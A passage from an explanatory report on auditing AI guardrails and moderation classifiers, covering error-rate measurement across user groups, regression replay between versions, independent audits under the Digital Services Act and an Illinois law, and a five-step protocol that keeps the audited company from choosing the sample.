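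Precision is a poor basis for comparing groups. The guardrail in the example would have a precision of 15% in a group where one request in 1,000 breaks the rules and 65% where one in 100 does, even though it treats harmless requests from both groups alike. The auditor should compare the share of harmless requests that the guardrail blocks in each group.

Companies often don't know a user's age, ethnicity or profession, and collecting this information for an audit would create a privacy problem. An auditor can instead write pairs of test messages that differ in one respect, such as dialect or whether the user mentions being a nurse, and run them through the guardrail.

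Checking many groups also produces false alarms. If each check has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, 20 independent checks have a 40% chance of at least one. An auditor who finds an unusual rate in one language should repeat the measurement on fresh cases before reporting a problem.

### Running old cases through a new version

The company can reuse the audited cases whenever it changes the guardrail. Suppose it keeps 1,500 harmless messages and 500 violations, with the reviewers' judgements. Version 3.2 wrongly blocks 120 of the harmless messages, and version 3.3 blocks only 70. The company should also compare the two versions message by message, because the new version may have fixed 80 of the old mistakes and made 30 new ones. Those 30 may have something in common, such as a programming language. The new version may also miss violations that the old one caught.

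If engineers tune a classifier on these cases, its results on them will be inflated, so the auditor should keep some of the cases secret and replace them regularly. The judgements can also be wrong. Kirgis and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks in a test of customer-service agents. Excluding those tasks raised the agents' average score from 20.8% to 40.0%. If a language model does the judging, they recommend checking its labels against human labels on cases not used to write its instructions.

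Replay can also show why a guardrail misses violations. Bluesky labels images automatically by applying published rules to scores from a commercial image classifier. Singh and colleagues ran 336 labelled images through a reconstruction of this system, which flagged 311 of them. They then searched for unlabelled images that resembled the labelled ones and found 36 unsafe images that both Bluesky and the reconstruction had missed. The classifier scored 22 of these below the threshold. It gave the other 14 high scores in categories that Bluesky's rules ignore, so lowering the existing thresholds would probably not have helped for those.

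The company can't use old cases to test how the new version handles a kind of abuse that began last week, so it also needs a fresh random sample after each release.

### Who carries out the audit

Outsiders have little reason to trust a guardrail audit by the company's own staff, even if it is done every week. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. According to the European Commission, they must publish the report within three months of receiving it, along with their response to the auditor's recommendations. These requirements apply to OpenAI because ChatGPT has been designated under the Act.

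These audits examine whether a company meets its legal obligations, so they may not produce an error rate for any classifier. *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), by the accounting firm KPMG, covers 23 services, 19 of which received a negative overall opinion. The auditors gave positive opinions on 79% of the individual obligations and negative ones on 6%. X received a negative overall opinion because of the number of open EU investigations, although it received none on any individual obligation. Readers can therefore learn very little from the overall opinion about how well a service's filters work. KPMG also found that the reports did not consistently disclose how the auditors had tested each obligation.

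Starting in 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers of frontier AI models, under a law signed in July 2026. It is the first US state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Laws of this kind focus on severe risks, so auditors may pay more attention to the dangerous requests a guardrail misses than to the harmless ones it blocks.

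### When the company chooses the sample

An independent auditor can reach the wrong answer if the company selects the cases. The company could leave out a week when the classifier malfunctioned, or all conversations in languages its reviewers don't read, without intending to mislead anyone. OpenAI's first set of transcripts for METR was unrepresentative simply because of how the company had searched for them.

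Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who work at Meta, acknowledge in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that the audited company controls the sample size, the category boundaries and the rules for counting duplicates, and that a smaller sample makes an embarrassing finding less likely. They want outsiders to set these in advance. They also warn that an audit will find nothing wrong if the classifier, the appeal reviewers and the auditors all misread a rule in the same way.

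A description of a sampling method is weaker evidence than access to the method itself. Analysis Group's *YouTube's VVR Methodology* assesses how YouTube estimates the share of views that go to videos breaking its rules. The reviewer studied extensive descriptions of the sampling and calculations but did not examine the code. The descriptions are enough to judge whether the method is sound, but not whether YouTube followed it.

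*Doing Audits Right?* (2025) notes that a sample collected after moderation contains only what is still publicly accessible, so it omits the removed posts that an auditor needs to estimate precision. Outsiders who rely on public material cannot sample private chats with an AI model at all.

The auditor can take control of the sample in five steps:

1. The company lists every decision in the period by identifier, including the allowed ones, and gives the auditor a digest of the list and the records.
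2. The auditor checks the length of the list against an independent count, such as the number of requests billed.
3. Only then does the auditor draw the random numbers that select the cases. The company can't have prepared those cases in advance, and the digest exposes any later change.
4. The company produces every selected record. If 60 of 1,000 are missing and 20 of the other 940 decisions are wrong, the auditor reports an error rate between 2% and 8%, before allowing for sampling error.
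5. The auditor replays some of the cases through the stored version of the guardrail, to confirm that it produces the recorded scores.

Auditors need access to the full list of decisions, the selected conversations and a working copy of the guardrail. A few auditors could read the conversations, with names removed, on the company's premises and take away only their judgements. The Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest services to study risks to society. That data might include the labelled samples used to calculate a published recall figure.

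Appeals allow one check that needs no sample. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a company that promises to keep wrongful removals below 3%, makes one million removals and reverses 47,000 of them on appeal. The company has missed its target unless more than 36% of those reversals were themselves unjustified, for example because the user supplied new evidence. Wronged users who didn't appeal could only make the true figure worse. But the check can't show that a company has met its target, and a company could avoid failing it by granting fewer appeals. The Act also doesn't require anyone to set a target in advance.

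A guardrail is hardest to audit under zero data retention, because the provider has no conversations to hand over. Customers could share their own records, but those who agree may not be typical. The auditor can also send test messages to the guardrail. The results would show how it treats those messages but not how often real users send similar ones, which the auditor would need to know to calculate the guardrail's precision.
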